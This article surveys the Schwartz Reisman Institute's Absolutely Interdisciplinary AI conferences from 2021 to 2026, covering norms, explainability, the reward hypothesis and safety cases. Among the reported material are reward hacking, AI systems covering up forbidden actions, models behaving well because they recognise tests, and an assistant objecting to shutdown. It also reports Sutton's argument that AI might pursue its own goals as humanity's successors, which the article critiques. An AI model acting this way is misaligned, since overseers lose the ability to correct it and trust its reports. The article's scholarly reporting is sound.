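# Absolutely Interdisciplinary: the Schwartz Reisman Institute's annual AI conference in Toronto, 2021 to 2026

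## What the conference is, and its first edition in 2021

Absolutely Interdisciplinary is the annual academic conference of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, a research institute at the University of Toronto. The first edition took place in November 2021 and the sixth in May 2026. Every edition has dealt with artificial intelligence (AI), and above all with how to make AI systems serve human values.

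The university created the institute in 2019 with part of a gift of 100 million Canadian dollars from Gerald Schwartz, founder of the investment firm Onex, and Heather Reisman, founder of the bookseller Indigo. The gift also helped fund the Schwartz Reisman Innovation Campus, the building where the conference has met since 2024. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, was the first director, and the early programmes reflect her interest in how societies make and enforce rules. By 2026 the director was David Lie, a professor of electrical and computer engineering.

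In most sessions, two or more speakers from different fields discuss a shared question with a moderator, and a group discussion follows. The Schwartz Reisman Institute chose this format because, according to the conference website, AI researchers often work on much the same questions as people in other disciplines, but from a different angle. At the second edition, Peter Loewen, then an associate director of the institute, told the audience that the organisers were "trying to break out of the regular conference format". The speakers may share little except the question, so the conversation is wider than on an ordinary panel of specialists with shared methods, but technical claims are probably checked less closely.

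A few terms recur in every edition. *Alignment* means making an AI system act in accordance with human values or intentions. The difficulty is clear in *reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent (a program that chooses actions) by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The agent pursues exactly the reward its designer chose, so a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of litter it picks up may learn to tip out the bin and start again. In a *multi-agent system*, several artificial agents act and learn in one environment, so each has to cope with others whose behaviour keeps changing.

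The organisers use *norm* to mean a formal or informal rule about what people should do, as distinct from what most people do. Their examples range from what to wear to a funeral to not injuring others. *Normativity* is the capacity of a group or agent to make, follow and enforce such rules, and a *sanction* is the penalty for breaking one, such as a cold look or a prison term. The distinction between rule and habit matters for machines because a system that learned to drive only by copying drivers would adopt their usual speed, which on many roads is above the limit.

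| Year | Dates | Place and mode | Theme | Reported scale | Public recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4–6 November | Online | Human and Machine Normativity: New Connections | 13 speakers, over 270 participants | None known |
| 2022 | 20–22 June | Online | No single theme | 8 panels, 30 presenters | Six sessions |
| 2023 | 20–22 June | University of Toronto, in person; main sessions also online | No single theme | 23 speakers | Keynote and six sessions |
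| 2024 | 6–8 May | Graduate workshop online; main conference in person, Schwartz Reisman Innovation Campus | No single theme; alignment and social impact prominent | 28 speakers | All sessions |
| 2025 | 29 May | In person, same campus | AI governance, risk and safety | Two keynotes and two other sessions on the programme | Edition listed on the institute's videos page |
| 2026 | 13 May | In person, same campus; two speakers by video link | AI systems as social actors, their cognition and their governance | 14 speakers on the programme | Unconfirmed |

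The figures in the scale column count different things, so they cannot show whether the conference grew. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2022 explores new solutions for a changing technological landscape* counts presenters, the University of Toronto's *Researchers explore shifting AI landscape at Absolutely Interdisciplinary conference* counts speakers for 2023, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's event page *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2026* lists names in advance. The main conference has become shorter, however. It lasted two days through 2024 and has lasted one day since the 2025 edition, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2025*.

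Recordings matter because a programme lists only what the organisers planned. The institute has posted pages of videos for the 2022 and 2023 conferences, and the University of Toronto School of Graduate Studies announced that every 2024 session was on YouTube. For 2021, the best public record is a written report with short quotations from the talks.

### Why Hadfield thinks alignment needs a theory of norms

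The institute first planned the conference for 16–18 June 2021, and Olivia DiGiuseppe, a staff member, sent those dates to a mailing list for philosophers of science in April. The conference took place on 4–6 November instead. The institute announced the new dates in *Absolutely Interdisciplinary conference sets out to explore new connections in human and machine normativity* (2021), which gives no reason for the change and in which Hadfield still looks forward to the speakers' arrival "in June".

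Hadfield opened the main conference with a talk named after its theme. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New ideas and connections as Absolutely Interdisciplinary takes off*, she called a deeper theoretical understanding of normativity "key" to building AI that is aligned with human values. In her view, engineers will not get AI systems to respect social rules without an account of where those rules come from, who enforces them, and how a newcomer can tell what they are.

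Her argument appears in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), written with the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They compare the reward that a designer gives a machine with a contract between two people. No contract covers every case. A removal firm's contract doesn't mention the vase in the hallway, but the removers walk round it anyway because law and custom supply the missing term. A machine that has only the written reward has nothing to fill such gaps. Adding instructions helps less than one might hope, because the customs that fill the gaps differ from place to place and change over time. On this view, the machine needs something like the human ability to consult the surrounding laws and customs.

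In the abstract of her talk *The Foundations of Cooperative Intelligence*, Hadfield argues that humans would not exist without their evolved capacity to cooperate, and that the ability to read the rules of one's group and help maintain them is at the core of human intelligence. She rejects the usual view that individual intelligence comes first and cooperation builds on it.

One can accept the comparison with contracts and doubt the rest. A language model, trained to predict text, can explain what to wear to a funeral in a great many countries, and nobody had to write a theory of norms first. That weakens the claim that theory must come before competence. It does less damage to the claim about participation, because a system may know a rule perfectly well and still break it when breaking it pays. Human groups deal with that gap partly through sanctions, and the conference devoted a session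 to how those work. (Hadfield came back to the place of artificial agents in human rule systems in 2024, with the philosopher Peter Railton.)

### The minimal parts of a normative system

On 6 November Hadfield moderated "Cooperative intelligence", with the anthropologist Sarah Mathew of Arizona State University and Joel Leibo, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind. Their question, according to the programme of the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2021*, was what minimal components a system needs for a human-like normative system to emerge. In the programme's description of such a system, people come to represent some behaviours as rules, sanction those who break them, and have further rules about how and when to sanction. Psychologists call these further rules *metanorms*. They vary a good deal between societies, as *Individuals adapt how they punish social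 norm violations through social observation* points out, so people presumably have to learn them.

Punishment can help explain why people cooperate, but it leaves open why people punish. Punishing takes time and invites revenge. People who leave it to others benefit from the same orderly group with less effort and risk, and if enough people do this, both punishment and cooperation stop. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the evolutionary literature, calls this the second-order free-rider problem. It singles out warfare as one of the large ventures whose evolution is hard to explain, since the scope for cooperation shrinks as groups grow.

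Mathew has run a long project among the Turkana, herders in Kenya with no centralised political authority, and she spoke about them at the conference. The project's central publication is *Punishment Sustains Large-Scale Cooperation in Prestate Warfare* (2011), by Mathew and the anthropologist Robert Boyd. Turkana men raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. Raiders can be killed, while a man who turns back on the way, or hangs behind when the shooting starts, still shares in the security that the others win. Mathew and Boyd gathered accounts of recent raids and found that warriors fought in large parties, mostly with men who were neither their kin nor their daily companions. Some deserted or showed cowardice, and the community punished them with penalties including fines and collective beatings.

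So a large group can sustain cooperation that demands sacrifice without police, courts or a chief. Collective punishment may also explain how the Turkana get round the free-rider problem, since a penalty that many people impose together burdens each of them only slightly and exposes no single punisher to revenge. As is common in fieldwork, the evidence relies on what participants recalled and lacks a comparison group of otherwise similar Turkana who do not punish cowards, so how much of the cooperation is due to punishment can only be inferred.

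Leibo took the opposite approach to the question, telling the conference that his group was trying to "reverse engineer human social intelligence and cultural complexity". If researchers can build a population of artificial agents that develops norms, they can remove parts and see what stops working, which nobody can do with the Turkana.

Two months after the conference, Köster, Hadfield-Menell, Everett and colleagues, including Hadfield and Leibo, published an experiment of this kind, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Their agents forage for berries in a simulated landscape and learn by reinforcement. One sort of berry is poisonous, but its harm is delayed, and by then the agent has done so many other things that it cannot easily tell what caused it. Agents can also punish one another. If a berry is taboo, the environment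 marks any agent that eats it, and punishing a marked agent rewards the punisher and penalizes the offender. The researchers compared a world with no taboo, one with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and one with that taboo plus a second on a harmless berry.

The useful taboo helped agents learn to avoid the poison better than they did without a rule, because punishment follows the forbidden berry much sooner than illness does. Adding the pointless taboo raised the agents' overall returns further, although it put good food off limits. With two forbidden berries, more agents break a taboo, so those still learning to punish get more practice. When the researchers probed what individual agents had learned, they found that enforcement came before compliance, because an agent has no reason to avoid a taboo berry until others have become competent at punishing it.

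Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Hadfield had already given a different reason why pointless rules might be useful, in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019). They define a silly rule as one with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. Members of a group are often unsure whether its important rules still have force, and occasions to test those rules are rare and dangerous. Silly rules come up constantly and take little effort to follow. Someone who sees neighbours still objecting to the wrong funeral clothes has some evidence that they would also object to theft. The benefit in that model is information, whereas in the berry experiment it is training, and finding one effect doesn't prove the other.

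It is doubtful how much of this carries over to people. The experimenters wrote the taboos, so the simulation doesn't show where rules come from. The marks make every offence visible and beyond dispute, whereas a Turkana community has to establish whether a man was a coward or merely unlucky. The gain from the silly rule also depends on the agents learning slowly. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reported the better outcomes in the middle stages of training. A child can learn from a single scolding what these agents learn through long trial and error, and may benefit much less from the extra practice. The result also doesn't justify any actual taboo, because real pointless rules can fall hardest on people with little power, and the simulation doesn't include differences such as caste.

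The simulation's weakest assumption is the reward for punishing. By rewarding agents for enforcement, the researchers assumed away the second-order free-rider problem that makes human punishment puzzling. There is now evidence that payment changes the effect of punishment among people. In the experiments in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025), bystanders could earn money by punishing selfish players, and the players they punished went on to contribute less to others. Alam and Rai's explanation is that punishment ordinarily carries a message about the group's norms and the punisher's motives, and a profit motive undermines that message. The simulation could not have produced this effect under any settings, because its berry-eating agents don't consider why they were punished and register a penalty only as a lower number.

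Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Eugene Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, again including Leibo, did not write the rule in advance. Their agents observe all punishment in the group, learn from it to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and have a built-in motive to punish as the group does. Norms then emerge, some of them useful, which gives a simple answer to the question put to the session. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (2022) applies the same general idea to necessary jobs that bring little reward, which self-interested learners otherwise leave undone.

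Other researchers make different minimal assumptions. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) assume that most others follow some shared set of rules, and infer the rules from what those others do and avoid doing. A newcomer can therefore learn a group's norms without waiting for someone to be punished. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that people may need very little specialised psychology for norms. Humans and other animals like what is familiar, and unexpected events put them on edge. Since approved behaviour is generally also common, a person who is simply friendlier towards the familiar will reward conformity and punish deviance without representing a rule. If that is right, a good deal of everyday enforcement needs neither a classifier nor a motive to uphold norms. But it does not obviously explain why the Turkana impose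 fines and organised beatings, which seem to require more than unease at the unfamiliar.

Leibo took this programme of research back to the conference in 2023, with the psychologist William Cunningham.

### Ants, fairness, ethics and Shakespeare

The other sessions are less well documented. "Social organisms and social AI" paired Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at OpenAI and the University of British Columbia, with Deborah Gordon, a Stanford biologist who studies how ant colonies work without central control. Clune designs algorithms meant to keep generating novelty, as evolution does, and he admitted that researchers have "very little idea" how nature produces so much complexity. Gordon drew on Clune's work on modularity, the organisation of a network into partly separate units, to discuss what makes an ant colony's networks robust. She insisted that variation and selection come from the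 relation between organisms and their surroundings. The session contrasts with the one on norms, because an ant colony coordinates large numbers of animals without rules in the conference's sense, and an ant that switches tasks is not breaking one.

Moritz Hardt and Deirdre Mulligan, both then at the University of California, Berkeley, discussed fairness in machine learning. Hardt had helped write one of the field's standard definitions in 2016. Under it, a lending system is fair if applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. The definition is useful because a computer can check whether a system meets it, but it relies on the existing data about who repays and doesn't address whether lending should be automated at all. Mulligan studies the legal and institutional side, where fairness may mean a right to be heard or to appeal. According to the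 institute's report, the two considered how to incorporate these broader notions and how racial, gender and economic inequities hinder this.

"Computational ethics" was about whether AI creates radically new moral problems. The programme gave three reasons to think so: programmers must express ethical concepts mathematically, one algorithm may make an enormous number of decisions, and responsibility for the outcome becomes unclear. The speakers were Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, and Johanna Thoma, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, and their examples included self-driving vehicles. Thoma's paper *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) shows why scale can matter. A single driver may reasonably be cautious, giving up some average benefit to avoid a small chance of disaster. A manufacturer or regulator that sets the behaviour of a million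 cars faces a nearly certain overall outcome, which makes that kind of caution harder to justify. The right attitude to risk therefore depends on whose behalf the car acts on, a question that rarely arose when each driver decided alone.

Another panel introduced the new Cooperative AI Foundation and a new journal, *Collective Intelligence*. The foundation funds research on cooperation in AI, and Eric Horvitz, a trustee of the foundation and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, said its money could help coordinate a scattered field. Jessica Flack of the Santa Fe Institute presented the journal, which is founded on the observation that biological and social systems consist of many interacting parts, each with its own partial view of the world. The day before the main conference, the institute's graduate fellows ran a workshop on techno-utopias, with papers on subjects including smart homes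 in science fiction and the outsourced labour that produces training data.

The first day of the main conference ended with a performance. David Rokeby, a media artist who directs the university's BMO Lab, and his colleagues had further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Shakespeare's plays. Three classically trained actors performed its output live as it appeared. Much of it made only partial sense, and the actors had to find a meaning for each line while speaking it. Rokeby said they wanted to take the output seriously and "think about what it means to interpret" it, rather than make good theatre.

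## 2022 and 2023: explaining AI decisions, and whether reward can describe goals

The second edition took place online in June 2022. Its session "Explanation and justification in AI" dealt with the kind of reason people should get for a decision made with AI, for example when a judge relies on an AI system to decide about bail and the defendant asks why. The background to the session was Hadfield's proposal, in *Explanation and justification*, that AI should be "justifiable", meaning that its operators should be able to show that a decision fits society's rules, which is different from showing how the software reached it.

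### Babic's case against post-hoc explanations

Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, began with the difference between interpretable and opaque models. People can read the whole decision procedure of an *interpretable* model, such as a table that adds two points for each missed court date. They see only fragments of an opaque, or "partial view", model. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* records three reasons she gave for using opaque models anyway. They are more accurate in some domains, especially with images and sound. Large systems combine many models, so even simple parts become hard to trace. It is also convenient to train an opaque model and offer a partial view of it later. But a partial view can mislead, just as a snapshot of one flat patch of ground can hide the mountain it belongs to.

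The partial view usually takes the form of a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces afterwards. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate one well-known method, LIME, with Steve, an applicant refused a loan by an opaque model. LIME fits a simple model, which adds up weighted factors such as income and debt, to the opaque model's behaviour in cases close to Steve's. Steve then learns that a somewhat higher income would have got him the loan. However, the weights hold only for applicants much like him, just as a straight line touching a curve follows it only near that point. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights from the same method.

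Boris Babic, a philosopher and statistician then at the University of Toronto, told the session that this isn't much of an explanation. He compared it to a court clerk saying that a judge denied parole because the prisoner wore an orange shirt. The clerk's reason may fit the case perfectly and still have played no part in the judge's thinking.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues had made the argument at length in *Science* in July 2021, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because users falsely believe they understand the model. The explanations can also be unstable, since changing a few pixels in a scan may produce a quite different one. And because they only approximate the model, they may mislead people investigating a mistake. Babic and colleagues want regulators to examine how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and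 to rely more on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices.

Medicines are the model for this. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades although nobody fully understands how it works, and patients trust it because of the testing and the institutions behind it. Babic and Doshi-Velez agreed in the session that people currently overvalue mechanistic explanations.

The comparison is persuasive for a device that detects irregular heartbeats, where later tests can show whether the device was right. It works less well for bail, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have fled, and because a defendant has a claim to contest the decision, unlike a patient taking a pill. Babic and colleagues themselves make an exception for decisions about justice, such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. For these they would use an interpretable model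 from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate. The comparison also depends on testing that often didn't happen. According to the *Science* article, most AI medical devices had reached the American market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring give the best reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025). They accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, and argue that approximations can still be useful, as idealised models are in science. Human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and others rely on them. The strongest evidence they cite is a 2024 experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists' accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher with an overlay marking the areas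 that had influenced the AI than with the opaque system alone. With the overlay, they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that in other experiments explanations increased people's uncritical reliance on the machine or made the human-AI team perform worse. They also note that one method produced reassuring pictures for an untrained network. So the benefit has to be shown for each device, which is the test Babic proposes for everything else. If a trial shows that doctors do better with the overlay, he has little reason to object to it. His argument remains strong against laws that require an explanation whether or not it helps anyone.

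Most of this debate concerned systems that classify an image or score an applicant. Today's language models can write out their reasoning as an explanation, but the text may omit much of it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. His team at Anthropic once aimed mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on inspecting a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour and on research that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

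These methods examine the model's internals, so Babic's objection to LIME doesn't directly apply, though Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve and evaluate them. They also address a weakness in the comparison with medicines. A pill works the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but Lindsey mentions AI systems that tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Good trial results are therefore weaker evidence about such systems than about paracetamol.

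### The reward hypothesis

The third edition, in June 2023, was the first held in person. On its second day, Hadfield moderated a session between Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Julia Haas, a philosopher of mind at DeepMind. They discussed a claim that Sutton made in 2004 and called the reward hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, as quoted in Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to the "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum" of the reward, a single number that the agent receives.

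Researchers often write the sum with a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 two steps later. If γ is 0.5, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the agent takes the 1. If γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, and the agent waits. Two agents with the same rewards but different discounts can therefore make opposite choices, so the discount is part of the goal.

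Reward in this sense differs from pleasure. According to Taha, the session treated pleasure and pain as biological signals of reward that sometimes diverge from it, as when an athlete endures painful training for later success. That example mostly illustrates foresight, since the athlete may expect success to bring plenty of pleasure. A clearer case is an addict who keeps seeking a drug they no longer enjoy.

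Sutton also applied the hypothesis to morality. *Can artificial intelligence replicate human decision making* (2023), a report in the university's student newspaper, The Varsity, quotes him as saying that moral decisions are "all hedonism, but value functions make it hedonism with foresight". A value function predicts future reward. Haas went further than Sutton about the mind. In her view, the brain continually evaluates features of the world in terms of reward, so that reward shapes even what people perceive and remember. She was more cautious than Sutton about ethics. Moral thinking is full of errors, she said, and the hypothesis should not be the complete guide to a theory of ethics, though it can help explain why something *seems* wrong to a person.

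Haas's limit is sensible. If people once approved of slavery because approval brought them reward, that would explain their judgement but would not justify it. The two speakers agreed that reward is fundamental to moral cognition and decision-making, but disagreed about exactly how reward relates to pleasure and pain and whether to recognise AI agents as individuals.

The hypothesis can look impossible to refute. If someone picks up litter, the reward is other people's approval, and if nobody is watching, it must be a private satisfaction. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, gave it more definite content by working out which goals it excludes. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, meaning sequences of what an agent observes and does, and of gambles between histories. They then prove that a reward which depends only on the latest step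 can express the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

- *Completeness*: it covers every pair of options, if only to rate them equal.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: a preference for A over B survives when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
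- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by the discount for that step.

A goal that ranks safety strictly above output fails the continuity condition. For example, the owner of a chemical plant might always prefer the plan with the lower chance of an explosion, and consider output only to break ties. Let A be a safe day that yields ten tonnes, B a safe day that yields five, and C an explosion. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But a gamble with any chance of an explosion is worse than B, and a gamble with no such chance is just A, which is better than B.

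A reward, by contrast, always trades safety off against output. If each tonne earns a reward of 1 and an explosion brings a penalty of a million, the agent will prefer the gamble to B once the chance of an explosion falls below about one in 200,000. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never removes it.

Bowling and colleagues also analyse goals of the form "maximise this, but keep the average of that within a limit", which can violate independence. A factory manager who must keep average emissions under a cap will prefer a clean plan to a dirtier one that makes more goods but exceeds the cap. If a coin toss decides whether the factory runs at all that day, the average emissions of both plans halve, and the dirtier plan may then fit under the cap and become the preferred one.

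*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the hypothesis doesn't allow for goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. Justice and mercy may be such goals, if there is sometimes no fact about how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, in some environments, no reward based on the latest step can capture even some very simple tasks, such as choosing differently in two rooms when it doesn't matter which choice goes with which room. This failure is mild, because an agent that remembers its earlier choice can avoid it.

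A defender of Sutton could reply that nobody really ranks safety strictly above output, since anyone who did would never start the plant. For a known and finite list of plans, a large enough penalty also leads to the same choice as the strict ranking, but the designer of a general-purpose agent doesn't have such a list. Even when a goal meets all five conditions, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward exists. To write that reward down, people would have to know how they rank every possible history, and Hadfield's comparison with incomplete contracts suggests that they don't.

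### Should AI always share human goals?

The day before, Sutton had appeared with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, in a panel called "Value alignment?", which Hadfield also moderated. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes Sutton's talk as a challenge to the idea that AI systems should always share human goals. Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human objectives are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define them. He argued that people with different goals manage to live together, so AI agents might be free to pursue their own goals too. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, but considered it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He thought they might eventually become humanity's "successors", and that people should welcome this.

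The analogy with human society is the weakest part of this argument. People with different goals live together under laws, but they have roughly similar abilities and need one another. A system that can copy itself and outperform everyone may not need anyone else. Under Sutton's own hypothesis, an agent's goals also come from a reward signal that the agent didn't choose. "Letting an AI set its own goals" would then mean letting it pursue whatever its developers happened to reward, which again raises the question of whose values it serves. The charge of slavery depends on whether such systems have interests that can be harmed, which can't be settled by pointing to their power.

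Agüera y Arcas agreed with much of the talk, including the difficulty of deciding whose values count. He objected to equating intelligence with dominance, which he said distorts the debate about existential risk. He said of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones that "there's virtually zero instances of that in the historical record". Sutton replied that he, too, wanted to avoid dominance.

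The historical claim is true only if extermination has to be deliberate. Humans have driven many species to extinction, mostly by hunting them for food or taking their land, and people who worry about advanced AI usually fear that kind of indifference more than malice. The panel did conclude, contrary to Sutton's talk of inevitability, that technological progress has had unforeseen reversals, so culture and individual decisions can matter.

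Hadfield shares some of Sutton's doubts about building fixed human preferences into a machine, but draws a different conclusion. In her 2025 talk *Alignment is social*, she argued that AI should fit in with the changing rules of human groups. On that view, an AI system might have its own goals, as a citizen does, but would still be accountable to those around it.

### Learning from others

Two other sessions used reinforcement learning to study social life. In 2022 the philosopher Jennifer Nagel explained that people start choosing whom to learn from at an early age, and that many hypotheses about why this is useful are impossible or unethical to test on humans. Natasha Jaques of Google Brain tests such ideas on artificial agents. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, she designs rewards that encourage agents to learn from others, and showed that agents that can do this adapt better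 to new environments. An agent can learn from others without copying them. When the car ahead brakes, for example, a self-driving car should consider what the driver may have noticed, and may do better to change lanes than to brake too.

In 2023 Joel Leibo returned with William Cunningham, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, to present simulations of coordination games. Players in these games do well by matching one another's choices, as drivers do by keeping to the same side of the road. According to the University of Toronto, they used the games to study the origins of coalition-building and in-group bias, the habit of favouring members of one's own group. If bias appears among agents that start with no loyalties, the benefits of coordination may be enough to produce it. That result would count against the view that bias requires an inborn hostility to strangers, though it would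 not prove that human bias arose this way.

In 2022, the computer scientist Kate Larson and the evolutionary theorist Richard Watson asked when a collection of agents becomes an agent itself. Watson answered that the relationships between the parts must change, and that putting the parts into a new container is not enough.

### Platforms, rights, classrooms and work

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, raise the problem of reward on a much larger scale. Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley told the 2022 audience that a platform runs hundreds of these systems, which optimise for more than one kind of engagement, and that they are essentially voting systems. If so, heavy users get more votes than others, and people who can't resist a quarrel are voting to see more of them. Taylor Owen of McGill University wanted regulation that changes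 how companies design these systems and gives users, researchers and regulators access to data. Both men were working on ways to involve the public, including citizens' assemblies.

Anna Su, a legal scholar in Toronto, argued that human rights could be the foundation of a digital constitution. Existing rights would have to extend to digital life, new rights would cover situations that exist only there, and all would express shared values such as equality and democracy. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Schedule* for 2022 mentions technology companies that act as "private sovereigns". Human rights law is hardest to apply to these companies because it mainly binds states. A panel on data discussed trusts that would give researchers working for the public good access to private companies' data. Aziz Huq, a law professor from Chicago, said on the panel that companies control personal data without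 clearly owning it.

ChatGPT had been public for about half a year by the 2023 conference, and it changed the programme. In the opening keynote, Agüera y Arcas said that people were feeling "a bit of existential angst" because they would soon no longer be the smartest things on Earth. He noted that some people use "artificial general intelligence" to mean superintelligence and others use it to mean consciousness. He described the self as a story that people tell and keep editing as they deal with others.

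In the session on classrooms, the education scholar Lauren Bialystok asked what is wrong with handing in an essay by ChatGPT. She suggested that teachers punish it as a failure of originality without having decided how much originality matters or whether it must be individual. The economist Daniel Rock presented findings on which occupations large language models are most likely to affect. People who process information are more exposed, but exposure can help as well as harm them. If AI makes one part of a job cheaper, another part may become more valuable, so exposure doesn't necessarily lead to unemployment.

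The last session was about creativity. The poet Polly Denny presented her experiments in writing with text-generating systems, and the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles argued that computational media have cognitive capabilities although they are not alive.

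## 2024 and 2025: moral agents, catastrophic risk and the loss of human influence

The main conference of the fourth edition, in May 2024, opened with a session on what artificial agents need in order to live among people. Gillian Hadfield, the institute's director until the end of 2023, spoke with Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan. According to the programme in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2024*, they would discuss what it might mean for an AI agent to have moral or normative competence, and whether the two differ.

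### Does an agent need morality or only rules?

On Hadfield's account of normativity, an agent is normatively competent if it can work out which rules a group enforces, follow them and help maintain them, even if the rules are bad. A morally competent agent would recognise what matters in a situation, such as somebody being in pain, whether or not a rule mentions it.

Children seem to draw this distinction early. In a 1981 study by the psychologist Judith Smetana, preschoolers tended to say that hitting would be wrong even without a rule against it. They were more willing to accept sitting in the wrong place at story time if no rule forbade it. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), Railton treats sensitivity to morally relevant features as something people learn, and argues that artificial agents could acquire a version of it without being full moral agents.

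The two competences can lead to different actions when a group has bad rules. Suppose a hospital puts an AI assistant on a ward where the staff, by custom, don't tell patients about minor errors in their care. An assistant with only normative competence might notice that nurses who break the custom get cold looks, and keep quiet. One with moral competence would see that the patient has a reason to know. Hadfield's approach offers a partial answer, because the law and the medical profession have rules too, and an assistant that understood norms well would know if those rules required disclosure. But that answer fails when a whole society's rules are bad, as when the law made it a crime to help people escape from slavery.

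This doesn't mean developers should build machines that act on their own moral judgement, because such machines would be hard to correct when their judgement was wrong. A more modest aim is an agent that can recognise a wrong that no rule forbids and refuse to take part or alert a person, without breaking rules on its own initiative. Such an agent would need both kinds of competence.

The previous day's graduate workshop included a session on weapons, "Harming virtuously". The organisers noted that lethal AI systems are already in use, although discussions of alignment often assume that AI should do no harm. A drone that kills the person its operator selected is aligned in the sense that it did what the operator intended. Making it follow the operator's intentions more closely wouldn't settle whether the killing was justified, which is a question about the operator and the laws of war.

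### Safety cases and where a model's habits come from

Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at Toronto who was also working on the alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, spoke in 2024 about how to show that an AI system doesn't pose a catastrophic risk. According to the programme, he would begin with AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic introduced in 2023 and modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A developer must take stricter precautions as a model's abilities become more dangerous. Level 3, for example, covers models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks.

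A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks one large claim into smaller ones until each can be supported with evidence. For a weak model, the developer may only need to show that it can't do the harm, for example because experts spent weeks trying to get its help with a biological weapon and failed. Once a model can give that help, the developer has to show that safeguards would stop people from getting it. If the model might evade the safeguards itself, the case also depends on what the model is inclined to do.

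Inclinations are hard to establish by testing, since a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Grosse's proposal was to study where they come from. *Training data attribution* means estimating which training examples are responsible for a model's output. The obvious method is to leave out one example, train the model again and compare, but nobody can afford to do that for billions of examples. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimate the effect without retraining. For a model with a single adjustable number, the formula would be:

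influence = −(*f*′ × *L*′) ÷ *H*

Here *f*′ is how fast the score of the output changes as that number rises, and *L*′ is how fast the error on the training example changes. *H* measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in the number. If *f*′ is 3, *L*′ is −2 and *H* is 4, the influence is 1.5, so giving the example a little more weight in training raises the output's score by about 1.5 times the added weight. Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, so *H* is very hard to calculate.

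Grosse and colleagues applied the method to a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. In a small model, the most influential texts only shared phrases with the reply, while in a model with 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the most influential texts dealt with themes such as survival and humanlike emotions in machines.

Such a finding could matter to a safety case. A model that echoes science fiction is a different problem from one that resists shutdown because its later training rewarded it for finishing tasks no matter what. The programme mentions using attribution to measure how each stage of training affects a model's behaviour, but the 2023 study covered only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Attribution also starts from an output that somebody has already noticed, so it can help explain a known bad behaviour but can't show that there are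 no others. A safety case for a capable model needs some assurance that there are none.

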